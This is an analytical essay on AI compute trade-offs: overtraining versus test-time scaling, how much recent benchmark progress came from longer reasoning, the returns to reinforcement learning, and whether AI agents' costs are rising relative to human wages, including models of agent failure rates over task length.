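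Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, worked out what changes when users will make repeated attempts. For a model with N parameters, D training tokens and k attempts per question, they count

training compute = 6ND

inference compute = 2Nk

The second formula gives the compute per output token, so the total compute a real service uses also depends on the length of each attempt and the number of questions. Roberts and colleagues set a separate limit on each quantity and looked for the values of N, D and k that gave the best results within both limits.

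Because N appears in both formulas, halving the size of the model pays for twice as much training data and twice as many attempts. Their first scaling law predicts the loss, a measure of error, as

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

where everything except N, D and k is a constant from the fit. With both budgets fixed, a smaller N raises the second term but lowers the third and fourth. The Chinchilla rule balances only the terms for N and D. Adding a term that improves with more attempts makes the best model smaller. Their second law predicts success rates directly and allows for some questions being much harder than others. It recommends even smaller models with even more data.

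The researchers checked the prediction with 21 small models trained on far more data than the Chinchilla rule recommends. On LAMBADA, where a model must supply the last word of a passage, the best of these had 37 million parameters and succeeded 49.9% of the time. With the same training and inference budgets, the best model trained in the usual way had 455 million parameters and succeeded 27.3% of the time. By the formulas, the small model was trained on about 3,100 tokens per parameter and had 27 attempts, while the larger one was trained on about 21 tokens per parameter and had two attempts.

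Small models did better on all eight tasks, though on one of them both success rates were below 0.2%. They also did better after further training on particular tasks, but the best size was then slightly larger, probably because models trained on so much data are harder to adapt.

All the models in the experiment had fewer than a billion parameters, and the tasks were simple. A question counted as solved if any attempt was right, which favours the models with 27 attempts. The laws also don't cover long chains of thought or agents, so they don't establish how small a model for agent work should be.

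Developers already train small models on far more data than the Chinchilla rule recommends, mainly to make each use cheaper. Google trained Gemma 2 9B on 8 trillion tokens, or about 890 per parameter. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that models have been shrinking by about 42% a year relative to the size the rule recommends.

### How many tasks justify a larger training run

Suppose a developer wants a model to score 70% on questions like those in GPQA-Diamond. The developer can either train it with 10²⁴ operations and use more tokens at inference, or train it with 10²⁵ and use fewer. The table combines Ruiloba Portilla's token counts with model sizes from the Chinchilla rule.

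| | Smaller training run | Larger training run |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute (operations) | 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ |
| Parameters | 91 billion | 289 billion |
| Tokens per question | 8,100 | 560 |
| Operations per question | 1.5 × 10¹⁵ | 3.2 × 10¹⁴ |

The larger run takes an extra 9 × 10²⁴ operations once and saves about 1.15 × 10¹⁵ on each question, so

break-even volume = 9 × 10²⁴ / (1.15 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 7.8 billion questions

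A service with 300 million users who each ask one question a day would pass the break-even volume in 26 days. If the exchange rate were 1.4 orders of magnitude instead of 1.16, the break-even volume would fall to about 4 billion questions.

When tasks are longer, the larger training run breaks even after far fewer of them. If the larger model needs 1 million tokens per task and the smaller one needs 14.4 million, the larger run breaks even after about 4.4 million tasks. At 100 times those token counts, it breaks even after about 44,000. The developer has to reach that volume before a newer model replaces the larger one. For a model used for six months, 4.4 million tasks means about 24,000 a day. These figures assume that the exchange rate between training and inference compute for short questions also holds for long tasks, which nobody has measured. If the smaller model can't do the task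 with any amount of inference compute, there is no break-even point and the developer needs the larger run.

Villalobos and Atkinson cite an older study comparing two families of language models: Cerebras-GPT, which was trained by the Chinchilla rule, and Pythia, which was trained on more data for its size. Cerebras-GPT used less compute for training and inference combined up to about 200 billion generated tokens, and Pythia used less beyond that.

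A developer who can vary training continuously should keep increasing it until a further increase no longer saves an equal amount of inference compute. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* shows that reaching a given performance takes the least total compute when training uses a share r/(1 + r), where r is the exchange rate, and inference for all users together uses the rest. The training share is half for r = 1, two-thirds for r = 2, and 40% for r = 0.66, the rate that accounts for the smaller model using less compute per token. The two totals therefore stay fairly similar even if the estimated exchange rate is far off, as long as the developer is still on the sloping part of the curve.

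### Rare tasks and mass use

Extra inference takes far less compute than extra training when a valuable task comes up rarely. The smaller model in the example would use about 2.6 × 10²¹ operations to do a thousand tasks at 14.4 million tokens each, less than a three-thousandth of what the extra training would take. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, replacing one order of magnitude of it with inference could make models capable of such tasks up to about 17 months earlier. The gain is smaller where the model is close to the vertical arm of its curve, or where nobody can tell which of its answers is right.

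For mass use, the extra inference soon costs more than the training it replaced. A developer that expects billions of questions or millions of long agent tasks does better to train more, spending much of the additional compute on training a fairly small model on more data. Villalobos and Atkinson expected AI companies to offer the public models that are cheap to run, while using more inference to get greater ability for themselves or a few customers. An ability that first appears at a very high inference cost can therefore reach the mass market later through more training, if there is enough demand to cover the cost of that training.

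## How much recent progress came from inference spending

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025), Ord tried to measure how much of the improvement from ordinary language models to the first reasoning models came from better training and how much from longer reasoning. Ord attributed 63% to 92% of the improvement to longer reasoning, depending on the benchmark. Epoch AI had earlier used the same test results to estimate the share at about half.

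### Ord's method

For this calculation, Ord compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he assumed was its starting point. He plotted the reasoning model's score against the number of tokens it generated, on a logarithmic axis, and the points lay close to a straight line. He then extended the line back to the number of tokens the older model used, to estimate how the newer model would score at that length. The difference between that estimate and the older model's actual score is the gain from training. The rest of the improvement comes from longer reasoning.

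On MATH level 5, a set of competition problems for high-school students, the gap was 6 percentage points. Reasoning for up to 30 times as many tokens added another 28, so the extra inference accounted for 28 of the 34 points gained, or 82%. Ord repeated the calculation for GPQA Diamond and for a practice version of the AIME.

| Benchmark | Gain from training (points) | Gain from longer reasoning (points) | Share from longer reasoning |
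|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

### Why Epoch AI's figure was lower

Anson Ho and Arden Berg made the other estimate in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, published in August 2025. They estimated how much more training compute an ordinary model would have needed to match a reasoning model. For the same two Claude models, they found it would have needed about ten times as much, with a plausible range of 1 to 100 times. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed about half of this gain, on a logarithmic scale, with its extended thinking switched off. Ho and Berg credited that half to training and the other half to longer reasoning.

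But even with extended thinking off, the newer model wrote two to three times as many tokens as the older one. Ho and Berg count the benefit of that extra text as training, while Ord counts it as inference. On Ord's line for MATH level 5, each tenfold increase in tokens adds about 19 points, so two to three times as many tokens would add 6 to 9 points. Counting those points as training instead of inference raises training's share from 18% to between 34% and 44%. Most of the disagreement on this benchmark is therefore about how to classify the extra text. Ord's choice makes more sense for anyone who pays by the token, and Ho and Berg warned that the longer outputs made their split uncertain.

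### What the split can and cannot tell

Both estimates of the split come from one pair of models, and other pairs could give very different answers. *ReasonLab* (2026) reports that switching reasoning on raised accuracy on multiple-choice questions six times as much for GPT-5.4 as for Claude Sonnet 4. Accuracy jumped when reasoning was switched on but barely rose at higher settings, so a straight line would fit those results poorly. At the medium setting, models used only 7% to 20% of the reasoning tokens they were allowed.

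Fitting a straight line to a bounded score is most problematic for the mock AIME, on which the older model scored very low. Ord concedes that the line exaggerates the 92% figure, but finds that any reasonable S-shaped curve still attributes much less of the gain to training than to inference. The assumption about the starting model threatens his conclusion less, because if Claude 3.7 Sonnet also benefited from other improvements, reinforcement learning accounts for even less than the 6 points.

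A harder problem is that the effects of training and longer reasoning don't simply add up. Reinforcement learning taught the model to make good use of 30 times as many tokens, so much of the 28-point gain needed both. Ord's method measures the gain from training first, at the old reasoning length, and credits the rest to inference. If the older model had instead been made to write 30 times as much, and its score had risen by only 5 points, longer reasoning would get credit for 5 of the 34 points and training for 29. Neither order is wrong, but neither Ord nor Epoch AI measured the second one.

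Ord describes the gains as inference scaling that reinforcement learning made possible. The 82% figure is most safely read as the share of the gain that required paying for more tokens. Ord estimates that a user who wouldn't pay for more tokens than before would have gained 6 of the 34 points.

### Returns to reinforcement learning

In a second essay that month, *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord argued that further reinforcement learning would soon become a very expensive way to improve models. OpenAI's o1 charts had suggested that matching the gain from 100 times more inference takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Ord checked this estimate against a chart from the launch of o3, on which accuracy on a version of the AIME rose from about 26% to 88% as training increased 10,000-fold. That is 15.5 points per tenfold increase, compared with about 16.5 on the o1 training chart and 30 for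 inference.

Ord's other check is weaker. o3 needs about three times as many tokens as GPT-5 to reach the same scores on two benchmarks, which would fit the rule if GPT-5 had ten times as much reinforcement learning. But Ord has no figure for GPT-5's reinforcement learning and infers the tenfold increase from the rule itself.

Reinforcement learning at first improved models with little extra compute because it started so small. If it uses 1% as much compute as the original training, a tenfold increase raises the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times the original, or about 9%. Once it uses as much compute as the original training, the next tenfold increase raises the total from 2 to 11 times the original, which is 5.5 times as much. Ord estimates that a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take about 1,000 times more inference. Since reinforcement learning needs twice as many orders of magnitude,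 the same jump would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning compute, which no developer could afford.

Epoch AI, which called the data behind Ord's estimate thin, argued in February 2026 that training has probably become more efficient since. While reinforcement learning was a small part of the bill, OpenAI had little reason to economise on it. This is a reasonable guess about OpenAI, not a measurement, but the study Epoch AI cites does show how much the training method matters. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted the results of many training runs with an S-shaped curve:

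R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

Here R is the share of attempts that succeed after C units of compute, R₀ is the starting level, A is the ceiling, M is the compute at which half the gain is reached, and B sets the steepness. If R₀ is 0 and A is 1, going from 20% to 80% takes 16^(1/B) times as much compute. For B = 0.3 that is about 10,000 times, as in Ord's estimate. Doubling B to 0.6 would reduce it to about 100 times, the same as Ord's figure for inference, and so remove the whole difference between the two.

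Khatri and colleagues found that training methods differ in how steeply performance rises with training compute and in the ceiling it reaches. Keeping the hardware busier during training mainly made the rise steeper, while using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Most of these experiments used a model with 8 billion parameters and mathematics problems similar to those in its training, so they don't show OpenAI's returns.

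The evidence for such forecasts covers only short ranges. Researchers accurately predicted the second half of a 100,000-GPU-hour run from the first half. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds predictions reliable up to about twice the compute in mathematics, with more variation in coding and planning. Ord's millionfold figure extends a trend across six orders of magnitude, so it is at best a rough warning about rising costs.

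### Turning costly runs into training data

Inference spending can also produce training data. A developer runs a model at great length or many times on each problem, uses a test or a proof checker to discard the failures, and trains a model on the remaining solutions. The new model learns to produce such solutions with fewer tokens or fewer attempts. The developer can then repeat the process with the new model on harder problems.

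Suppose a model writes 100,000 tokens per attempt and succeeds one time in ten. Each correct solution then takes a million tokens on average, and 100,000 solutions take 100 billion. If training on them produces a model that solves similar problems on the first attempt with 20,000 tokens, the new model saves 980,000 tokens per problem. Excluding the compute used for training, the savings equal the 100 billion tokens spent after about 102,000 problems.

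Parts of this process are well documented. Epoch AI notes that DeepSeek trained its V3 model partly on the outputs of an early version of R1, a method called distillation. The models in Eliassi-Rad's experiments also learned from R1. Khatri and colleagues used a related method, reinforcement learning, in which the model attempted each problem 16 times and was adjusted towards the attempts graded as successful. Anthropic made Claude's reasoning much less wordy between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4, but that alone does not show that distillation was responsible.

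Leading developers may be repeating the full cycle, each time with a better model, but this is an inference because the public data do not show it. In an analysis for MIRI, Ruiloba Portilla finds the conditions in place, since developers increasingly favour small models that are cheap to run and the cost of generating solutions is falling fast. The cycle can also pass on errors, because the next model learns from any wrong solutions the test accepts. Epoch AI adds that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks, which may exaggerate how much ability they have absorbed.

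Distillation makes Ord's split harder to interpret. If it lets a new model solve a task in 5,000 tokens that took the old one 50,000, a comparison at 5,000 tokens would attribute the gain to training, even though the gain began with expensive inference. The developer paid for that inference once, so users no longer pay for it on every task. Distillation also makes it harder to find a starting model unaffected by reasoning training. V3 had already learned some of R1's reasoning this way, so comparing V3 with the final R1 would understate what reasoning training added.

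### The speed-up in Epoch AI's capabilities index

Ord's calculation covers three benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many into one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Using data from September 2026, Epoch AI found that the highest score rose by 6 points a year among non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and by 14 points a year among reasoning models. The reasoning trend also started higher, at about 137 when o1-mini came out in September 2024. The non-reasoning trend was then just below 133, and the gap between them equaled about nine months of progress at the earlier rate.

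Some of the record scores reflect extra inference compute. Five of the 13 reasoning models that set records are OpenAI's Pro versions, which use more compute per answer. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7, compared with 158.7 for GPT-5.5. But this extra compute explains little of the faster trend. From o1-mini to the standard GPT-5.5, the index rose 22 points in just over 19 months, which is still nearly 14 points a year.

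*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) fitted eight types of curve to early data on four measures and checked how well each predicted later results. Separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best overall on three of the four measures: the index, METR's 50% time horizon and a combined mathematics score. Several other accelerating curves also did well, so the evidence for a speed-up is stronger than the evidence for a break at one date.

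The timing is consistent with an effect from reasoning models, but it doesn't show how much of that effect came from inference spending. Within a few months, developers increased inference compute, did much more reinforcement learning and taught models to write out their reasoning. Epoch AI also counts every model released after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, so its two lines largely compare an earlier period with a later one. Any other improvement in the later period, such as better training data, would be included in the difference. Tillman thinks test-time scaling was probably responsible, but he bases this on the same trend.

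The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no speed-up. It is a set of unusual machine-learning problems that gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. The lack of a speed-up could mean that faster progress depends on being able to use more inference compute. It could equally mean, as Epoch AI suggests, that developers had not trained for tasks of this kind. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real change could have gone unnoticed. The other three measures focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where automatic checks make reinforcement learning easiest, so progress elsewhere may have accelerated less.

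### Newer models at the same token budget

If progress since the first reasoning models came only from generating more tokens, new models would do no better than old ones when both used the same number of tokens. Ord considered comparing generations of reasoning models the more important work left to do, and results from 2026 provide much of that comparison.

McFadyen and colleagues tested six models at matched budgets, which gives 15 pairs of a newer and an older model. The study's rank correlations imply that, at the largest budget, the newer model scored higher in 14 of the 15 pairs on each of TerminalBench and FrontierMath, in 13 on Humanity's Last Exam, and in 8 on HealthBench, where the result is no better than chance. Newer models also tended to need fewer tokens to start solving tasks, passing a 5% success rate at a smaller budget in 10 or 11 of the 15 pairs on each of the five main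 benchmarks.

Ruiloba Portilla finds the same upward shift on question-answering tests, where newer models score higher for the same number of tokens, but finds no steady trend in how much each extra token adds. Epoch AI's FrontierMath results also show a newer model needing fewer tokens for the same score. To reach about 27%, o4-mini used roughly 43 million output tokens in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 used roughly 5 million that December.

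Time horizons on cyber tasks allow a rough version of Ord's calculation for agents. AISI reports that one recent model had an 80% horizon of about 40 minutes with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 4 hours with 50 million. The best current models have horizons of about 2 hours and 14 hours at those budgets. The larger budget therefore multiplies the horizon by 6 for the first model and by 7 for the best current ones, while the change of model multiplies it by 3 at the smaller budget and by 3.5 at the larger. On a logarithmic scale, the larger budget accounts for about 60% of the total 21-fold increase from 40 minutes to 14 hours, but only because the budget grew 20-fold. At a fixed 2.5 million tokens, horizons still doubled every 4.7 months.

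Ord's conclusion therefore describes the arrival of reasoning models better than the progress that followed. Later models improved substantially without using more tokens, although on several agent benchmarks they also gained more from large token budgets than earlier models did. Ord could still be right to be pessimistic about reinforcement learning, because larger models, better data and distillation could all have raised scores at a fixed budget. Separating these causes would require intermediate versions of the models, which only the developers have.

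Comparing models at a single matched budget can also mislead. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (2026) shows that models' performance curves cross, so one model may lead at a small budget and another at a large one. Matching token counts also doesn't account for differences in price. GPT-5.2 used less than an eighth of o4-mini's tokens on FrontierMath, but its total cost was still about a third of o4-mini's because each token was more expensive. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that larger models and longer reasoning have offset, and in some cases outweighed, falling prices at the highest levels of performance. Users may therefore still be paying for part of the improvement at a fixed number of tokens on every task, through a higher price per token.

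## Whether agents are getting more expensive relative to human labour

Agents become less competitive with people only if the ratio of their cost to the cost of human labour rises, because longer tasks cost more for both. In December 2025 Ord argued that this ratio was probably rising and was already close to 100% for some models. A 2026 reanalysis of METR's data found a ratio near 3%, with no upward trend. Later data mostly support the reanalysis for self-contained software tasks, but on open-ended problems, where people keep finding improvements, agents lose their cost advantage as budgets grow.

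### Ord's hourly cost

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord argues that costs are rising. Over the seven years of METR's trend, parameters in leading models grew about 4,000-fold and tokens generated per task about 100,000-fold. Efficiency gains offset part of this growth, but few people had asked how much. If task length and cost both triple every year, the cost of agents relative to human labour stays the same, but if cost grows faster than task length, that relative cost rises with each new record task length.

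Ord calculates an agent's hourly cost by dividing the cost of a task at the agent's 50% time horizon by the length of that horizon. The hours are human working hours, so the result can be compared directly with a wage. Ord could not use METR's total spending because METR runs each model until its performance stops improving, and sometimes spends many times more than it needed to reach that point. He instead used a chart from METR's GPT-5 evaluation that plots the horizon each model reaches against the budget allowed per task, on logarithmic axes.

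On that chart, all points with the same hourly cost lie on a straight line with a slope of 1, because doubling both the budget and the horizon leaves the hourly cost unchanged. The human line is close to this, at about $120 an hour. The agents' curves rise steeply and then flatten. If c is the budget and H(c) the horizon reached with it, then

hourly cost = c / H(c)

Ord found each model's lowest hourly cost by drawing the line of slope 1 that just touches the model's curve, at a point he calls the sweet spot. Below this point, spending 10% more lengthens the horizon by more than 10%, so the hourly cost falls. After that, it rises. Ord says diminishing returns set in at the sweet spot, but they start slightly earlier. By the sweet spot, the gain from each extra dollar has already fallen to the average gain per dollar.

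He also marks a saturation point, where a 10% larger budget lengthens the horizon by only 1%. The threshold is somewhat arbitrary, as he says, but it is closer to what METR's headline horizons measure.

At their sweet spots, the agents cost between $0.40 an hour (Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and $40 an hour (o3). Near their limits they cost far more. Grok 4's cost rises to $13 an hour at the start of its plateau. GPT-5 costs about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, the same rate as a person. At its full horizon of an hour and a half, where it fails half the time, o3 costs $350 an hour. That implies a budget of about $525 for a task that a person would do for $180.

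Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs, both at the sweet spot and at the saturation point. Ord calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. He concludes that practical use will fall increasingly far behind METR's trend.

Ord acknowledges that his analysis rests on little data. The chart covers a handful of models, and he did not plot hourly cost against release date. Some models submitted answers only when their budget had almost run out, so their curves look flat where they were probably still making progress. The OpenAI figures are the least reliable, because METR estimated the costs of o3 and GPT-5 from those of o1, an expensive earlier model. Ord suspects that the true costs are several times lower, and warns against relying on the comparison with human pay. A second METR chart, which counts tokens instead of dollars, shows the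 same association between horizon and cost but a smaller gap between OpenAI's reasoning models and the rest. Epoch AI adds that every model in the analysis was state of the art at release, so the analysis does not show how much cheaper the same ability becomes later.

### Longer tasks or more compute per hour of work

Greenblatt's distinction between larger tasks and inference scaling bears on Ord's argument. Greenblatt describes each model's performance as a curve of horizon against budget. Early in the curve, a task twice as long costs the agent about twice as much, as it would a person, but later the curve flattens. A better model can extend the early part to longer tasks, so its costs can rise without making it less competitive with human labour.

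Greenblatt singles out gains that come from a higher ratio of agent cost to human cost because they can't be repeated for long. If the ratio has already risen from 5% to 50%, another tenfold increase would make the agent five times as expensive as a person.

He suspected that most progress in 2025 came from agents doing longer tasks at a similar cost ratio, with exceptions such as the work behind the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. His charts used invented numbers to illustrate the idea, so they are not evidence for it.

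Ord replied that the early part of some curves on METR's chart is steeper than Greenblatt assumed, with the horizon growing as perhaps the fifth power of the budget, which strengthens the case for treating that part separately. But the curves of successive OpenAI models cross, so the newer model is cheaper for some task lengths and more expensive for others. Ord also wrote that sweet spots and saturation points can become more expensive per hour even when the newer model's whole curve is better. This is true of saturation points but not of sweet spots. If the newer model does at least as well at every budget, it can reach the older model's sweet-spot horizon for the same money or less, so its lowest hourly cost can't be higher.

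Greenblatt replied that METR's curves show what an agent has achieved when it is cut off early, rather than the best it could do with that budget. An agent that leaves part of the task until its tokens are nearly gone, as GPT-5 did, looks much worse at small budgets than it could.

### A cost ratio near 3%

In comments on Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling*, readers suggested checking whether inference costs have doubled faster than time horizons, and linked to a more detailed study of METR's data on the same blog. That study, the 2026 reanalysis, uses the records of individual runs instead of Ord's chart. It multiplies each run's token count by the model's price and divides the result by the human cost of the task.

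The first test uses tasks that each model completed successfully and that were about 0.8 to 1.3 times as long as its 50% horizon. For current leading models, the median cost ratio is roughly 3%. The ratio has not increased as horizons have grown from minutes to hours, and wider or narrower selections of tasks show the same trend.

But a median near the horizon could miss expensive successes on longer tasks, which might be raising the horizon. The second test therefore compares cost ratios for successes on tasks of different lengths. The ratios are lower for longer tasks, which the author attributes mostly to selection, since the long tasks that agents finish are likely to be the cheap ones.

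The third test asks how fast horizons would have grown if nobody had paid more than a set fraction of human cost. For each model, the author fitted one curve to the probability of success and another to the probability that a successful run stays under the limit. Their product is

P(success within the limit) = P(success) × P(within the limit, given success)

and the affordable horizon is the longest task for which this is at least 50%. An agent that succeeds on 60% of tasks of some length, and stays under the limit in 85% of those successes, just qualifies with 51%.

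For models released after 2024, the affordable horizon doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, whether spending was capped at a quarter of human cost, capped at 1/32 of it ($3.75 an hour if human labour costs $120 an hour), or not capped. With a required success rate of 80% instead of 50%, it doubled every 2.8 to 3.1 months.

These figures suggest that the lag Ord predicts would grow slowly, if at all. A spending limit shortens the horizon at any given date. If it halved the horizon, what agents can do within the limit would trail the headline figure by one doubling, or about three months. That lag would grow only if the horizon under the limit also doubled more slowly. Even if the limit accounted for the whole difference between doubling times of 3.0 and 3.3 months, the lag would grow by only about one month a year.

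### Why a budget limit inflates the hourly cost

The two analyses differ so much because Ord divides a budget by a horizon, and that budget has to pay for tasks much longer than the horizon. METR fits a single curve to tasks of all lengths, so a success on an eight-hour task raises the curve and lengthens the 50% horizon, which is the curve's midpoint, even when that horizon is below two hours. In METR's chart, a run on an eight-hour task that has not finished within a small budget counts as a failure, so the horizon reaches its full length only once the budget is large enough for the long, expensive runs.

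GPT-5 shows the size of the effect. In the reanalysis, its successful runs on tasks of one to two hours cost a median of $1.29. But its 50% horizon reaches that range only with a budget of more than $10 per task, because above $10 most of the horizon's growth comes from successes on tasks of 4 to 16 hours. Dividing $10 by a horizon of 1.6 hours gives $6.25 an hour, while dividing $1.29 by 1.5 hours gives $0.86 an hour. The $6.25 figure is higher because it in effect spreads the price of a four-hour task over 1.6 hours.

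Ord's figure of $120 an hour for GPT-5 is even higher, partly because the chart priced its tokens at o1's prices. With more suitable prices, his method gives $5 to $59 an hour across the models in the reanalysis, which is 9 to 64 times their median hourly cost on successful tasks near the horizon. Because the error varies so much between models, an upward trend across a few of them, such as Ord's, could easily be an artefact. The trend could have held if the method had overstated every model's cost by the same factor.

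The sweet spots are harder to dismiss. The reanalysis suggests that the same problem probably affects them, perhaps less severely, but does not measure it.

Ord's approach also includes the cost of failed runs, which the median leaves out. A buyer has to pay for these because they don't know in advance which runs will succeed. Suppose GPT-5 fails half the time at this length and every failure uses the full $10. Each success then comes with one failure on average, for a total of $11.29. A person would charge $180 for an hour and a half. The ratio rises to about 6%, double the headline figure for current models but still far below one.

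### How well the 3% figure holds up

One weakness of the reanalysis is that it relies on successful runs. Among tasks of the same length, agents probably succeed more often on those that need fewer tokens, which makes the typical cost look too low. The author checked for this bias in two ways. At the 80% horizon, where most runs succeed and selection matters less, the ratios were still well below one, although o1-preview and o1 were noticeably more expensive. Including failed runs raised the medians for o1-preview, o1 and o3, whose failed runs were also expensive, and barely changed most of the others.

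METR's token limits could also hold the ratio down. A run that needs more tokens than METR allows counts as a failure, so a long task can enter the sample only if the agent completed it fairly cheaply. METR reduces this problem by checking whether its limits were sufficient, but the low cost of long successes is still partly a result of how METR selects them.

The prices are approximate too. METR's data give one token total per run, without separating input from output, so the author used the simple average of each model's input and output prices. Agents mostly process input, which is cheaper, so this method would make them look too expensive. If input costs $2 per million tokens and output $10, the simple average is $6, but a run with 95% input averages $2.40, before any discount for cached text. However, the approximation seemed reasonable when compared with the few runs for which METR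 had recorded exact costs.

A second pricing problem could hide a rising trend by making older models look more expensive than they were. The prices come from OpenRouter, which resells access to models and charged twice as much for Claude 3.5 Sonnet as Anthropic did. For some other models, the author had to use the price of a closely related model.

The harness also differed between models, which METR warns makes costs hard to compare. A harness that resends less history can considerably reduce the bill for the same model. The author argues that such differences would have to change costs by a factor of several to visibly affect the trend.

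None of these errors seems large enough to turn a ratio of 3% into 100%, which would take a factor of 33. The absence of a trend is less certain, because substituted prices, changes of harness and selected successes could hide a gradual doubling or tripling of the ratio. Even then, agents would be far cheaper than people on METR's tasks.

Ord commented on a draft of the reanalysis. In a discussion of his own essay, he said that a subset of METR's data is enough to raise the question and illustrate what an answer might look like, but not to settle it. I think that describes the essay fairly, but the essay's conclusion about a growing lag is stronger than his description.

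### The half-life model and the price of retrying

A low cost per attempt doesn't guarantee a low cost per success. For tasks longer than the horizon, the result depends on how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Ord proposed a simple rule in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025): an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time. Success then declines like the number of atoms in a radioactive sample. If T is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is

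P(t) = 2^(−t/T)

An agent with a half-life of one hour succeeds on 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks. One reason to expect this decline is that longer tasks have more steps, and failing any of them can end the attempt. Under this model, the 80% horizon (the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time) is about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth. If horizons double every seven months, agents would reach 80% reliability at a given task length about a year after reaching 50%, and 99% reliability about three and a half years after reaching 50%.

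The cost per success is the cost of one attempt divided by its chance of success, provided that attempts are independent and someone can recognise a correct result. If an agent costs a dollars per hour of human work, this comes to

cost per success = a × t × 2^(t/T)

A person paid w dollars an hour charges w × t. The agent is cheaper for tasks shorter than

T × log₂(w/a)

Halving the agent's price lengthens this limit by one half-life, while doubling the half-life doubles the limit. Stakenborg (2026), in *Agent Economics*, used the model to argue that cheaper tokens alone can't make long tasks viable. The example assumes that the agent has a half-life of five hours and takes 80 steps, at $0.22 each, for every hour of human work. It also assumes somewhat higher costs on longer tasks because of accumulated history, and a person who costs $150 an hour. The table leaves out the cost of checking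 the work. Its last two columns replace the constant failure rate with the slower decline that Ord now thinks more likely.

| Task length | Human cost | Success, constant rate | Agent cost per success | Success, slower decline | Agent cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $150 | 87% | $20 | 77% | $23 |
| 4 hours | $600 | 57% | $135 | 55% | $142 |
| 8 hours | $1,200 | 33% | $507 | 40% | $419 |
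| 16 hours | $2,400 | 11% | $3,235 | 25% | $1,417 |
| 40 hours | $6,000 | 0.4% | $243,000 | 9% | $10,600 |

With a constant failure rate, a week-long task takes an agent 256 attempts on average and costs about 40 times as much as a person. Stakenborg concludes that longer half-lives matter much more than lower prices. This follows from the essay's formula, but Stakenborg exaggerates the effect, writing that doubling the half-life to ten hours would move the break-even point from 12–16 hours to 40–60. Under the formula, it would move from about 14 hours to about 27.

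With the slower decline, the same week-long task takes 11 attempts and costs less than twice as much as paying a person to do it, and the 16-hour task costs less than paying a person. So the steep rise in cost that Stakenborg describes comes largely from the assumed shape of the curve.

### Evidence against a constant failure rate

METR's data do not fit a constant rate well. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, where the half-life model predicts about three times. Hamilton (2026) refitted the data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool in survival analysis that lets the failure rate change over time:

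P(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^κ)

Here λ sets the overall scale. The failure rate is constant if κ is 1 and falls as the task goes on if κ is below 1. Every model had a κ below 1, and the best models were mostly between 0.6 and 0.9. People had a κ of about 0.37. For a given 50% horizon, a lower κ means a higher success rate on very long tasks and a lower one on very short tasks.

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted this result and dropped his earlier hypothesis. He puts the typical κ at about 0.6, the value used in the last two columns of the table, and sees little change in it as models have improved. Models have improved by failing less often at every stage of a task. If a single attempt costs 3% of what a person would be paid for the task, retrying is cheaper than hiring a person for tasks up to about 5 times the 50% horizon if the failure rate is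 constant throughout the task, and up to about 15 times if κ is 0.6.

But the data don't show that the Weibull curve is right either. Hamilton found that it fitted better than METR's logistic curve for seven models and worse for another seven. The two curves nearly coincide in the middle and separate at the ends, where there are few tasks. According to Ord, the 99% horizon is 20 times shorter under the Weibull curve than under METR's formula. So nobody can say with much confidence what an agent would cost on work that needs 99% reliability.

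A falling failure-rate curve across tasks also doesn't show that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works through any one of them. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that differences between tasks can produce the same pattern. Suppose the failure rate is constant within every task, but half of the tasks have a half-life of one hour and the rest have a half-life of nine hours. Average success is 71% at one hour and 40% at four hours. With the same constant failure rate for all tasks, 71% success at one hour would fall to 26% at four. The average falls more slowly because most of the remaining successes come from the easier group.

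This may explain why controlled tests still favour a constant failure rate. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) fitted several curves to 36 combinations of model and task, drawn from 10,664 runs, and found that a constant chance of failure per step fitted best in 28 of them. In the other eight, success stayed nearly perfect up to some length and then dropped sharply. Tasks from one generator are much more alike than METR's, so there is less variation to bend the average curve.

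Repeated runs can partly distinguish the two explanations. If each task has its own constant failure rate Z, the average success at length t is the mean of e^(−Zt), and the chance that four runs all succeed is the mean of e^(−4Zt), which equals the average success at length 4t. The length at which all four runs succeed half the time should therefore be a quarter of the ordinary horizon, however much failure rates vary between tasks. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's runs in which that length was only about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary horizon. Taken at face value, this implies that failure rates rise within a task, the opposite of what the Weibull fit suggests.

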